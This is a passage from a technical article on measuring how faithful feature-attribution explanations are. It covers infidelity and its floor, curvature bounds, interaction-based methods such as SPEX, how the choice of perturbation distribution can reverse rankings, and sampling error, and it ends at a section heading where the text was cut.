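For the small model with seven equally likely removals, φ* is (2.125, 0.625, 0.625) and the floor is 5/56.

| Attribution | Difference from φ* | Floor | Excess | Infidelity |
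|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser | (0, 0, 0) | 5/56 | 0 | 5/56 |
| Average of the next two | (−0.125, 0.125, 0.125) | 5/56 | 1/56 | 6/56 |
| Integrated gradients | (−0.125, −0.125, −0.125) | 5/56 | 3/56 | 8/56 = 1/7 |
| Occlusion | (−0.125, 0.375, 0.375) | 5/56 | 11/56 | 16/56 = 2/7 |

The floor makes up more than half of integrated gradients' infidelity but less than a third of occlusion's. Occlusion's infidelity is twice that of integrated gradients, but its excess over the floor is nearly four times as large.

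The matrix E[IIᵀ] determines how much a difference from φ* adds to the excess. The attributions in the second and third rows of the table both differ from φ* by 0.125 in every feature, but the excess is 3/56 for integrated gradients and 1/56 for the averaged attribution. Integrated gradients is too low on all three features, so its errors add up when the test removes several at once. The averaged attribution is too low on one feature and too high on the others, so its errors partly cancel. If the perturbations are independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, errors on different features neither add up nor cancel, and the excess is σ² times the squared distance between φ and φ*.

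### How curvature limits the gradient

For noise, the equivalent of an interaction is curvature, which includes both interactions and the model's bending along a single feature. Yeh and colleagues bound the gradient's infidelity in terms of curvature. They assume that the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of the model's second derivatives, is at most L everywhere the perturbations reach.

1. The observed change equals the dot product of I with the average gradient along the line from x to x − I.
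2. The gradient explanation uses the gradient at x instead. Its error is therefore the dot product of I with the difference between these two gradients.
3. A fraction t of the way along the line, the gradient differs from the gradient at x by at most t·L·‖I‖. Averaged over t from 0 to 1, this is L·‖I‖/2.
4. The error is therefore at most L·‖I‖²/2. Squaring and averaging gives

INFD(gradient) ≤ (L²/4)·E[‖I‖⁴].

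The bound in the paper uses L²/2, which is true but twice as large as necessary. L²/4 follows from the paper's argument, because the integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, and this is squared. No constant smaller than 1/4 would work, because f = x² meets the L²/4 bound exactly. Its second derivative is 2, and the gradient's error on a perturbation I is I². The floor can't be higher than the gradient's infidelity, so the bound also applies to the floor.

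Doubling the size of the perturbations multiplies the bound by 16, but when the perturbations are small, the variance of the observed changes grows only about fourfold. The share of the variance that the gradient fails to predict can therefore grow quickly with perturbation size.

The bound is loose for models with many features because it is calculated as if all the noise were in the direction of greatest curvature, which is almost never true of random noise. For Gaussian noise on d features, E[‖I‖⁴] is d(d + 2)σ⁴. In the small model, this gives a bound of 3.75σ⁴, compared with a true infidelity of σ⁴. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ of only 0.02 moves the image by about 7.8, and E[‖I‖⁴] is about 3,600.

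It also requires a twice-differentiable model, which excludes ReLU networks. Their Hessian is zero wherever it exists, because they are linear between corners, but the gradient's prediction can still be wrong when a perturbation crosses a corner. For example, if the input to a single ReLU falls from 0.5 to -0.5, the gradient predicts that the output will drop by 1, but it drops by only 0.5.

### Why infidelity can't compare models

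A model with less curvature or weaker interactions has a lower minimum infidelity, so its explanations score better even if the attribution method is no better. Suppose the interaction in the small model is a tenth as strong, so that f = 2·x1 + 0.1·x2·x3. Occlusion now gives (2, 0.1, 0.1). It still gets {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} wrong, predicting twice the true drop for {2, 3}, and its infidelity is still 3.2 times that of the minimiser. But its infidelity falls by a factor of 100. Dividing by the variance of the outputs doesn't solve this, since R² rises from 0.67 to 0.997.

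The adversarially trained MNIST network is a real example. The score of the minimiser for square removal is a good estimate of the lowest achievable score, so we can subtract it from the other scores.

| Attribution | Ordinary network: infidelity | Ordinary network: excess | Adversarially trained: infidelity | Adversarially trained: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.42 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
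| Integrated gradients | 1.78 | 1.32 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Minimiser | 0.46 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

Adversarial training reduced every infidelity score by a factor of about 7 to 9. The methods stayed in the same order, and the share of each score that is excess changed little, going from 81% to 83% for the gradient and from 74% to 71% for integrated gradients. Shrinking the network's output changes to a little over a third of their size would, by itself, have produced similar scores.

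Yeh and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoother gradients. They prove that, for a two-class model with logistic loss, the adversarial loss is at most

ordinary loss + ε·(average gradient norm) + (ε²/2)·(average of the largest Hessian norm nearby),

where ε is the size of the harmful changes that the training guards against. They infer that adversarial training in effect penalises both large gradients and large curvature. But the inequality points the wrong way for this inference. A small value on the right guarantees a small adversarial loss, while a small adversarial loss does not guarantee that the terms on the right are small.

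The inference about gradients is still reasonable. The worst small step changes the output by about ε times the gradient norm, so training against such steps should favour small gradients. The theorem gives much less support for the inference about curvature. Smaller gradients lower infidelity mainly by making the output vary less, so a lower score is little evidence about the quality of the explanations.

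Curvature also affects max-sensitivity. If the Hessian norm is at most L, the gradient can change by at most L·r within a radius r. A smoother model can therefore improve both of Yeh and colleagues' metrics without any change to the attribution method. Comparisons of infidelity across models should include the lowest achievable infidelity for each model.

### How large can the errors of additive attributions be?

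*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves lower bounds on the error of additive scores. It studies networks that make predictions by adding up one contribution per feature, but the same arithmetic applies to attributions. The deletion error is the absolute difference between the true drop in the model's output and the sum of the removed features' scores, added up over every possible set of removed features.

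One test case in You et al. is the product of d features that are each 0 or 1. When all the features are 1, removing one or more of them lowers the product by 1. A second case is the sum of two such products that share some features. You et al. express the search for the best scores as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and use it to compute lower bounds on the total error. They conclude that per-feature models can't represent even simple polynomials, because the computed bounds grow exponentially with d.

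For the single product, we can find the smallest total error exactly. All features play the same role, so we can give them all the same score. For even d, a score of 2/d is optimal and gives a total error of C(d, d/2) − 1, where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the features.

| Features | Possible removals | Smallest total error | Average error per removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
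| 4 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

The total error grows exponentially only because the number of removals does. The average error falls, because most sets contain about half of the features, and for those the predicted drop is close to the true drop of 1. But when only one feature out of 20 is removed, the predicted drop is 0.1 and the true drop is still 1. An additive attribution can therefore have a small average error over random sets and still understate the effect of removing any single feature by a factor of ten.

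*Sum-of-Parts* also proves that scores for groups of features can avoid these errors entirely. For a polynomial with m terms, m groups are enough. The small model has two terms, so it needs two groups, {1} with a score of 2 and {2, 3} with a score of 1. If removing any member of a group loses the group's whole score, these two scores correctly predict all seven drops, which no set of three per-feature scores can do. It is hard to find the right groups when the model's formula is unknown, so *Sum-of-Parts* trains a network to propose them for each input.

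### Fitting interactions in language models

An alternative is to keep the individual features and add terms for their interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the importance of these terms for text with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns a sentiment classifier's score from positive to negative. Additive methods give positive attributions to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" is usually a negative word. SPEX instead identifies the pair as a double negative.

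The method represents the model's output as a sum over sets of words. Each set has a coefficient, which enters the sum with a plus sign if the mask hides an even number of the set's members and a minus sign if it hides an odd number. For the small model, with si = 1 when feature i is present and −1 when it is hidden,

f = 1.25 + s1 + 0.25·s2 + 0.25·s3 + 0.25·s2·s3.

This is a Fourier transform, and it shows how much of the output's variance an additive explanation can account for. If all eight masks are equally likely, including the one that hides nothing, the variance is the sum of the squared coefficients without the constant, which here is 1 + 3/16 = 19/16. The pair contributes 1/16 to this variance, so the best additive explanation (with an intercept) has an R² of 18/19, or about 0.95. Adding the pair raises it to 1. The gain in R² from interaction terms therefore measures the additive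 explanation's unavoidable error as a share of the variance.

A text with hundreds of words has far too many sets of words to try them all. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, relies on the observation that only a few coefficients are large, mostly those of small sets, and chooses masks that let a decoding algorithm find the large ones. They measured R² on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with 10,000 random masks per text. For long inputs, SPEX improved on additive methods by up to about 20%.

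The original method needs about 20,000 model runs for a text with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large set of features matters, its smaller subsets usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one member from an important interaction were also important. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, are good at learning such patterns.

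1. Run the language model on randomly masked copies of the input, each hiding about half of the features.
2. Train the trees to predict the model's output from the mask.
3. Extract the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keep the largest, typically about 200.
4. Optionally, refit those coefficients to the original outputs.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They used film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, with models that included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, measured by R² on 1,000 new masks per input. But explaining a 256-word review took between 4,096 and 16,384 model runs.

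As the number of masks grew, LASSO's R² levelled off while that of ProxySPEX kept rising. This is expected given the floor, because more masks can bring the regression closer to the best additive explanation but not past it. The explanation with interactions isn't necessarily longer, either. About 200 coefficients, fewer than one per word, were enough for reviews of 256 to 512 words.

LASSO is the right comparison because it is fitted to the same kind of masks that the test uses. Butler and colleagues cite earlier results in which SHAP had an R² below zero on these tasks. Additivity alone can't explain this, since LASSO is also additive and does far better. In the decomposition, SHAP has a large excess above the floor. If SHAP were compared with an interaction method, both the floor and the excess would look like the benefit of modelling interactions.

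Work in 2026 has mostly refined these tools. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which extracts interaction scores directly from the trees. ProxySPEX approaches the same accuracy as it keeps more Fourier coefficients, but it needs much more computation. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that interactions in language models are sparse. It notes that exact extraction still takes exponential time in the worst case, and suggests considering only interactions among a few important inputs.

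### Is an additive summary still useful?

A better R² doesn't mean people understand the explanation better. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises SPEX for a "persistent semantic gap" between its output and the human annotations used to validate it. The annotators of HotpotQA, one of the question-answering datasets, marked which passages support each answer, but not how those passages combine. Kang and colleagues' agreement score has the same limitation. It counts how many members of each interaction the annotators marked, so it can't show that the grouping is right or that a reader could understand it.

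There is a good case for keeping the simpler explanation in many settings. If interactions raise R² by 15% to 25%, the additive fit already had 80% to 87% of the R² that the longer search achieved. Ancona and colleagues accept that attributions give only a partial explanation. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that its results are meaningful only relative to those assumptions. On this view, additivity is acceptable if readers know about it and can use the floor to see roughly how much it leaves out.

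The floor is an average, though, and can hide the cases that matter most to a reader. Over thousands of random masks of a long review, the interaction between "never" and "fails" may contribute very little to the error. A reader who wants to know how the model treated the sentence containing them would still conclude that it took "fails" as praise.

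## How is the perturbation distribution chosen, and can the choice reverse a ranking?

Drawing masks only from the sentence containing "never" and "fails", rather than from the whole review, would give the interaction between those two words far more weight and could favour a different attribution. The ranking can reverse completely even in a model with one feature.

### A reversal with one feature

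Sundararajan and colleagues argue against the gradient with the example f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2. The function is flat there, so the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients instead uses the average slope from a baseline of 0, which is 0.5.

If every perturbation is smaller than 1, the output does not change. The gradient predicts this correctly and has an infidelity of zero, while the average slope predicts changes that do not happen. If the perturbation instead removes the feature, x falls by 2 and the output falls by 1. The average slope correctly predicts a fall of 0.5 × 2 = 1, while the gradient predicts no change and has an infidelity of 1.

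| Drop in x | Infidelity of the gradient (0) | Infidelity of the average slope (0.5) | Slope with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1.5 | 0.028 | 0.104 | 0.15 |
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.31 |
| Always 2 (removal) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With uniform drops, the ranking reverses once the largest possible drop exceeds about 1.8. Neither attribution is wrong, because a small cut in x has no effect and removing x lowers the output by 1.

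Optimal scaling, which multiplies each attribution by its best-fitting constant, would hide half of this reversal. The two attributions would tie for small perturbations, because the best constant for the average slope is zero. The ranking for removal would stay the same, because no constant can improve an attribution of zero.

### The available choices

Whoever runs the test has to settle several things, and each setting measures something different about the model.

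| Choice | Setting | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | Additive noise | The response to changes around the present values |
| | Replacement | The difference between having the present value and having the baseline |
| Width of the noise | Narrow | The slope at the input |
| | Wide | The average slope over a region |
| Baseline value | Black or zero | Dependence on the pixel being brighter than black |
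| | Dataset mean | Dependence on the pixel differing from a typical one |
| | Blur | Dependence on fine detail |
| Features changed together | One | Each feature's effect with all the others in place |
| | About half | Effects averaged over many partial inputs |
| | All | The total difference from the baseline |
| Unit | Pixel | Dependence on isolated points |
| | Square, patch or segment | Dependence on a region |
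| | Word | Dependence on a word in its context |
| | Table column | Dependence on one recorded fact |

### Noise or replacement

Additive noise can move any feature in either direction. Replacement only moves a feature towards its baseline, so it has no effect on a feature that is already there. With a black baseline, replacing the black background of an MNIST digit changes nothing, so the test can't show whether a bright stroke there would have affected the model's output.

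The noisy baseline of Yeh and colleagues does change those pixels, because it replaces the whole image with noise around a black one. They report that the attribution fitted to this distribution highlights the region above a handwritten 6, where brighter pixels would raise the score. For Gaussian noise, however, the minimiser's value for a background pixel is the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the black image, which does not depend on the 6. The value therefore measures the effect of brightening that pixel in a nearly blank image, and it would be the same for every image classified as a 6 in which that pixel is background.

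Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, call the choice of distribution crucial because it determines whether infidelity can evaluate local or baseline-oriented attributions. To show how a mismatch affects ranked deletion, they trained linear models on loan records and on images of skin lesions, then replaced features with their mean values. The gradient scored only marginally better than random numbers, even though it describes a linear model exactly.

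For example, take f = 2·x1 + x2 at (−1, 3), with a mean of 0 for both features. The gradient is (2, 1), so ranked deletion replaces x1 first. This raises x1 from −1 to 0 and the score by 2, but under the test's assumption the score should fall. Replacing x2 would have lowered the score by 3. The gradient is correct, but it gives the effect of increasing a feature, and the test doesn't account for which way the feature moved. Iselborn and colleagues fix this by reversing the sign of the output change whenever the attribution and the perturbation have opposite signs.

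Infidelity doesn't have this problem, because it multiplies each gradient by the actual change in its feature. On a linear model, the gradient has zero infidelity under both noise and replacement. So if an attribution is in the right units, switching from noise to replacement can worsen its score only because the model is nonlinear.

### Width depends on the scale of the inputs

A noise width means little without the scale of the inputs. Iselborn and colleagues standardise their data and add noise with σ = 0.2, which is a fifth of a standard deviation. *FRInGe* uses σ = 0.02 on pretrained ImageNet networks with their default preprocessing, which puts pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the noise is added before the division, 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If it is added afterwards, 0.02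 is about 1 step. For images with a similar spread of brightness, Iselborn and colleagues' noise would be slightly more than twice as wide as *FRInGe*'s in the first case and ten times as wide in the second.

In a table, the same perturbation width can also mean different things in different columns. A change of a fifth of a standard deviation is ordinary for a bank balance. For a count of missed payments, it may be a fraction of a payment, so the test measures the model's response to a value that no real application contains.

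### What counts as absence

Even a baseline of "zero" can mean different colours. On MNIST, it was grey for Ancona and colleagues but black, the background colour, for Yeh and colleagues. Setting a blank pixel to zero therefore changes it only in the first test, so an attribution to the hole in a handwritten 0 could score well on one test and badly on the other.

Gevaert and colleagues compared replacing image pixels with the dataset mean, with random values and with a blurred copy of the surrounding pixels. The mean barely changes a pixel that was already close to average. Random values destroy more information but add speckle, and blurring avoids the speckle but may leave much of the information in place.

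Gevaert and colleagues measured how closely a metric's scores agreed when only the replacement changed. For ranked deletion on ImageNet, the rank correlations were between 0.75 and 0.87. For insertion, scores using the mean and the blur correlated at 0.89, but scores using the mean and random values correlated at only 0.54. They conclude that different replacements give largely redundant information and advise choosing one that suits the data before measuring. The advice is sound, but a correlation of 0.54 is too low to call two replacements redundant. The correlations also don't show whether changing the replacement can reverse a ranking of methods, because they compare scores across images for one attribution method at a time. They could all be high while two methods changed places. The comparison did not include sensitivity-n or infidelity.

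A replacement can favour attribution methods that use the same operation. *FRInGe* ran insertion and deletion tests with blur, and BlurIG had the best scores among the established methods. BlurIG is a variant of integrated gradients whose path passes through progressively blurred copies of the image, and *FRInGe* suggests the shared use of blur as a plausible reason for its scores. When the scoring also accounted for the size of the attributions, the paper's own method overtook BlurIG on Inception-v3, with an insertion score of 0.761 against 0.735.

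### How many features change together

For the small model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, changing how many features the test removes can reverse the ranking of occlusion and integrated gradients. Suppose the test removes each feature independently with probability p. Occlusion's attribution, (2, 1, 1), is wrong by 1 whenever features 2 and 3 are both removed, so its infidelity is p². Integrated gradients' attribution, (2, 0.5, 0.5), is wrong by 0.5 whenever exactly one of those two is removed, so its infidelity is 0.5·p·(1 − p). The two infidelities are equal at p = 1/3, where the test removes one feature on average. Occlusion has the lower infidelity if the test removes fewer, and integrated gradients does if it removes more.

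The Shapley kernel and a random mask both remove sets of every size, but they can weight those sizes very differently. The kernel's total weight on all sets of s features out of d is (d − 1)/(s·(d − s)). With 100 features, that total is 1 for size 1 and for size 99, but about 0.04 for size 50. A mask that hides each feature with probability one half favors sizes near 50 and almost never hides fewer than 30 features. This difference is probably part of why SHAP did so badly on the masked texts that Butler and colleagues discuss, while a regression fitted to such masks did well.

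Yeh and colleagues describe SHAP's win under its own kernel as a sanity check. Any other result would have pointed to a bug or to sampling error. The attribution fitted to squares beat SHAP under square removal on MNIST, but it must lose to SHAP under the Shapley kernel, even with the same network and images.

### Why scattered pixels make a weak test

Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a model can lose many isolated pixels and still classify the image. Suppose a detector responds to a bright 3 by 3 patch in an MNIST image and stays fully active as long as any of the nine pixels remains. If we remove 100 of the 784 pixels at random, the chance of losing all nine is about 1 in 150 million. The detector's output therefore never changes over any practical number of draws, and an attribution of zero for the whole patch gets a perfect infidelity score, even though the detector depends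 only on that patch.

Removing a square 10 pixels wide also takes out 100 pixels, but all from one place. If the square has to fit inside the image, it has 361 possible positions, and 64 of them completely cover a patch near the centre. The score therefore drops in about 18% of draws, and an attribution of zero is heavily penalised.

Yeh and colleagues proposed squares for this reason, and also because the number of possible pixel sets is far too large to cover. They suggest more complex masks designed for images as an alternative. The squares have side effects of their own:

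- A central pixel lies in 100 of the 361 positions and a corner pixel in only one, so errors near the edge hardly count.
- The largest squares cover 13% of an MNIST image and 22% of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 1.8% of an ImageNet image. The ImageNet scores therefore concern much smaller details, which may be one reason why they are so low.
- Adjacent pixels usually disappear together, so the test says little about how an attribution divides a total between them.

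Gevaert and colleagues instead remove whole segments, which an algorithm forms by grouping similar neighbouring pixels. They justified this variant, Seg-Sensitivity-n, as a response to noise in pixel-level scores, but it also deals with the problem of neighbours. On larger images, it ranked attribution methods more consistently from one image to the next than Sensitivity-n.

Seg-Sensitivity-n calculates the predicted change from each segment's average attribution, whereas sensitivity-n would use the sum. If one segment has 1,000 pixels and another has 250, and both average 0.01, their attributions add up to 10 and 2.5, but Seg-Sensitivity-n predicts the same drop for both. The printed formula also averages absolute values, which would discard the difference between evidence for and against a class, although the text describes a plain average. Summing the signed attributions would avoid both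 problems.

### Matching the unit to the attribution

The effect of perturbing pixels rather than segments also depends on how detailed the attribution is. LIME usually gives every pixel in an image segment the same value, so the change it predicts depends on the sum of the noise over each segment. If the noise is independent across pixels, it mostly cancels in that sum. For a segment of 500 pixels, the sum is typically about 22 times the noise on one pixel, compared with 500 times if every pixel changed by the same amount. LIME therefore predicts almost no change, whatever its settings.

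This may explain a puzzling result from Iselborn and colleagues. They tried 1,536 settings of LIME on a skin-lesion network and measured infidelity by adding noise to subsets of features. Nearly all the scores were within a fraction of a per cent of each other, which they treat as a weakness of infidelity. Raising or lowering all the values in a segment together would be a fairer test of LIME, and would show whether the metric or the noise caused the narrow range.

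Coarse tests do not always favour coarse maps. Gevaert and colleagues found that methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, and methods with fine ones, such as DeepSHAP, tended to do well on different metrics. But in their worked example on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most metrics and lost badly on a version of ranked deletion that removes segments.

Tabular and text features can be redundant, just as pixels can. If a loan application records both annual income and monthly salary, replacing one column leaves the same information in the other. Removing one fragment of a long word may leave enough for a language model to recognise the word. As with pixels, the remedy is to change the redundant features together and add up their attributions.

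### Is any attribution best for every distribution?

Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem rules out an attribution that fits a nonlinear model well in every neighbourhood of the input.

The one-feature model shows this. If x can drop by anything from 0 to 2, every attribution is wrong by at least 1/3 on some perturbation. A slope of 1/3 has the smallest maximum error, which is exactly 1/3. A lower slope falls further short when x drops by 2, and a higher one overshoots further when x drops by 1.

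But some attributions can't rank first under any distribution over these drops. The output's drop divided by the drop in x is between 0 and 0.5, depending on the perturbation, and a suitable distribution can make any slope in that range the best one. On every perturbation, though, a slope of −1 has a larger error than the gradient, and a slope of 3 has a larger error than a slope of 0.5.

The theorem also concerns the largest error, whereas infidelity is an average, so an attribution can fail badly on a rare perturbation and still rank first. The theorem applies only to a fixed attribution. A method that takes the distribution as an input, as the least-squares minimiser does, can have the lowest infidelity under every distribution, but its explanation changes with the distribution. When a paper claims that a method is more faithful in general, it helps to know under how many of the plausible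 distributions the method ranks first.

### Distributions in published work

Published tests differ in almost every one of these choices.

| Source | Perturbation | Scale or baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ancona and colleagues | Random sets of n pixels or words go to zero | Zero is grey on MNIST |
| Yeh and colleagues, square removal | One random square goes to zero | Zero is black on MNIST |
| Yeh and colleagues, noisy baseline | The whole image becomes a noisy baseline | The noise is centred on zero |
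| Gevaert and colleagues | Random sets of segments disappear | Inputs are standardised, so zero is the dataset mean |
| Butler and colleagues | Random masks hide about half of the features | Features are present or hidden |
| Iselborn and colleagues | Gaussian noise of width 0.2 on a subset of features | Inputs are standardised |
| Satkiewicz and colleagues | Patches change to a baseline, using the Quantus library | The baseline colour sets the size of the change |
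| *FRInGe* | Gaussian noise of width 0.02 | Default ImageNet preprocessing |

Three of these papers report infidelity on ImageNet photographs, but their scores describe different properties. *FRInGe* measures the response to a faint speckle, while Yeh and colleagues and Satkiewicz and colleagues measure the response to losing small regions. The three sets of scores are therefore not comparable, and there is no reason to expect a method that ranks first in one to rank first in the others.

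Tuning a method on infidelity can also favour it in the test. *FRInGe* selects its method's settings by a combined score that includes infidelity, insertion and deletion. This gives the method a little of the advantage that an infidelity minimiser has under its own distribution. Testing the same settings with wider noise or with removed regions would be informative.

### What can justify a choice

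The strongest justification for a perturbation distribution is that it matches the changes the explanation describes. A gradient describes the effect of small changes near the input, so noise is a fair test. Integrated gradients from a black baseline describes the difference between the image and a black one, so the test should use black too. If the test uses blur, a high error may only mean that the two baselines differ.

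The intended use of the explanation can favor a different distribution. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs predictions for changes that are possible, such as a lower balance, so a test that varies age doesn't help. A lender who has to explain why this application failed when others succeeded needs to compare its values with those of successful applicants. These two uses call for different distributions, and probably different attributions, even though the model and the application are the same.

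Yeh and colleagues chose a distribution to suit their question in an experiment with composite images, which showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They wanted to know which half a model relied on, so they used only two perturbations, removing the left half and removing the right half. Because the halves don't overlap, an attribution can predict both changes in the model's output exactly, and the fitted one had an infidelity of 0.00. Such a narrow test can miss redundancy. If a model could classify the image from either half alone, removing one would change nothing, and an attribution with zero infidelity would give both halves zero. Adding a third perturbation that removes both halves would reveal the redundancy.

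Domain knowledge can guide the size of the perturbations as well as their kind. For medical scans, the noise could match the variation between repeated scans of the same patient. For tabular data, replacement values could come from other real records, which also affects how realistic the perturbed inputs are.

Several perturbation distributions are often defensible. Infidelity under a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of the infidelities under each, so if one attribution has lower infidelity than another under narrow noise, wide noise and removal, it also has lower infidelity when the three are mixed in any proportions. This guarantee does not hold for correlations or for squared error after optimal scaling. For example, an attribution can have a higher correlation than another at every set size but a lower correlation when the sizes are pooled.

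## How is a score estimated, and what goes wrong in practice?

Infidelity is an average over every perturbation a distribution can produce. We could run all seven removals for the small model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3. But Gaussian noise can produce infinitely many perturbations, and a photograph has too many pixel subsets to try, so software averages over a random sample instead. The procedure for one input is as follows.

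1. Run the model on the input x and store its score.
2. Draw M perturbations from the chosen distribution.
3. Run the model on each perturbed input and store the observed change.
4. For each attribution under comparison, compute the predicted change for every draw and square the difference from the observed change.
5. Average the M squared errors. This is the estimated infidelity.
6. Divide the standard deviation of the squared errors by √M. This is the standard error, the typical gap between the estimate and the true value.

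The cost is M + 1 model runs, however many attributions we compare, because step 4 needs only dot products.

For sensitivity-n, we draw M sets of n features in step 2, move each set to the baseline in step 3, and compute a correlation instead of an average. A curve over ten set sizes with 100 sets each takes 1,001 model runs per input. The standard error of a correlation r is roughly (1 − r²)/√M, so 100 sets give an error of about 0.02 if the true correlation is 0.9 and 0.1 if it is 0.1. Reducing the second error to 0.01 takes about 9,800 sets. If there are few possible sets, we can run them all instead of sampling. For example, a table with 20 columns has only 190 pairs.

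### How fast the error shrinks

Suppose we test the small model at (1, 1, 1) with independent Gaussian noise of width 1. The gradient, (2, 1, 1), has a true infidelity of 1, and a slightly worse attribution, (2.1, 1, 1), has one of 1.01. The table gives the standard error of the gradient's score, then the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

| Draws | Gradient's infidelity | Difference, separate draws | Difference, same draws |
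|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.028 |
| 640 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Halving the error in the estimate takes four times as many draws. Most draws here give small squared errors and a few give huge ones, which is why 50 draws leave an error of 40% in the estimate.

Using the same draws for both attributions makes the comparison about 20 times more precise. The two attributions have nearly the same error on each draw, and the shared part cancels when we subtract one score from the other. A difference of 0.01 reaches twice its standard error after about 1,600 shared draws, compared with about 640,000 separate ones.

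The gain from sharing draws is sometimes smaller. When the test removes features from the small model's input, occlusion and integrated gradients fail on different removals, so sharing draws makes the difference between their scores slightly noisier for a given M. But sharing also halves the number of model runs, and for a fixed number of runs it never gives a noisier comparison of two attributions than splitting the runs equally between them.

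### Published sample counts

| Source | Draws per input | Inputs | Perturbed inputs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| *FRInGe* | 50 | 1,001 | 50,050 |
| Iselborn and colleagues, skin images | 640 | 3,072 | about 2 million |
| Iselborn and colleagues, credit records | 1,280 | about 1,660 | about 2.1 million |

The first two rows take almost the same amount of computation but suit different purposes. The error in a dataset average comes from the limited number of draws and the limited number of inputs, and more draws reduce only the first source. Suppose infidelity varies between images by about as much as its mean, and single draws are as uneven as in the example above. Then 1,000 draws on each of 50 images give the average to within about 14%, while 50 draws on each of 1,001 images give it to within about 3%. For a single image's score, the error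 is 9% with 1,000 draws and 40% with 50.

The assumption about images is realistic, since Satkiewicz and colleagues report an infidelity of 5.4 for PullbackAscent on ResNet50, with a standard deviation across images of 4.8. They also compare methods image by image, resampling the 1,000 differences 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. PullbackAscent's infidelity was 24.1 lower than GradientAscent's (interval 21.9 to 26.3). This paired comparison is a better basis for a ranking than two separate averages with error bars, because the bars can overlap even when the difference is consistent across images.

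Computing the minimiser takes more draws than scoring an attribution, because it is a regression with one coefficient per feature. Yeh and colleagues used 20,000. Fitting d coefficients to M Gaussian draws gives an error on new draws that exceeds the infidelity floor by a fraction of roughly d/(M − d − 1). With 20,000 draws, that is about 4% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and about 170% for a 224 by 224 photograph in blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, which has 12,544 coefficients. Yeh and colleagues add a small constant to the matrix when it can't be inverted, which should reduce this excess by an amount that is hard to predict. The minimiser's published ImageNet score of 0.04 may therefore be well above the true floor, whereas its MNIST score is probably close to it.

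### Directed Prediction Change

Iselborn and colleagues consider the sampling error a reason to replace infidelity for local attributions. On skin images, they ran the model on 640 noisy copies of each input, then repeatedly computed infidelity from random subsets of 20 to 640 of them. At each sample size, the scores varied so much that most attribution methods' ranges overlapped.

The paper acknowledges that the spread understates the true error because the subsets come from the same 640 draws and overlap. If no draw repeats within a subset, the spread is about 29% too small at 320 draws and is zero at 640, where every subset contains all the draws. The ranges also describe each method separately, so they don't show the uncertainty in the differences between methods, which may be smaller because all methods share the same draws.

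Their alternative, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), is a modified form of ranked deletion.

1. Choose a baseline. They use zero, which is the mean of each feature in their standardised data.
2. Sort the features by attribution.
3. Replace the next feature with its baseline value, run the model and record the change in the score.
4. Multiply this change by the sign of the feature's attribution and by the sign of the feature's movement.
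5. Continue until every feature is at its baseline, then repeat the whole process in the reverse order.
6. Compute the area between the two curves, giving early steps more weight. A larger area is better.

The printed formula for step 4 uses the sign of the feature's new value, which is the zero baseline, so taken literally it makes every score zero. The surrounding text instead describes the direction of movement, and the method works if movement means the old value minus the new one, as in infidelity. An attribution with the right sign then always counts as a fall in the score.

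The paper describes the order in step 2 as descending importance, and its proof about the undirected version uses signed values. Sorting by signed value can cause a problem. For f = 3·x1 + x2 − 3·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the gradient is (3, 1, −3). Removing features from the highest signed value to the lowest gives directed changes of −3, −1 and −3, and so does the reverse order, so the area is zero even though the explanation is perfect. Sorting by absolute value avoids this.

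DPC has another problem on images, because it sums the attributions and the movements of all the pixels replaced in a step before taking the signs. With 20 steps, each step replaces about 2,500 pixels. Take f = 3·x1 − x2 at (1, −2), with both features replaced together. The score falls by 5, as the gradient predicts. But the attributions sum to 2 and the movements to −1, so the signs disagree and DPC counts the fall as a rise. Iselborn and colleagues name conflicting directions as a likely reason for the weaker results on images. Using the sign of the dot product of the attributions and movements would fix the problem.

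### Does it measure the same property as infidelity?

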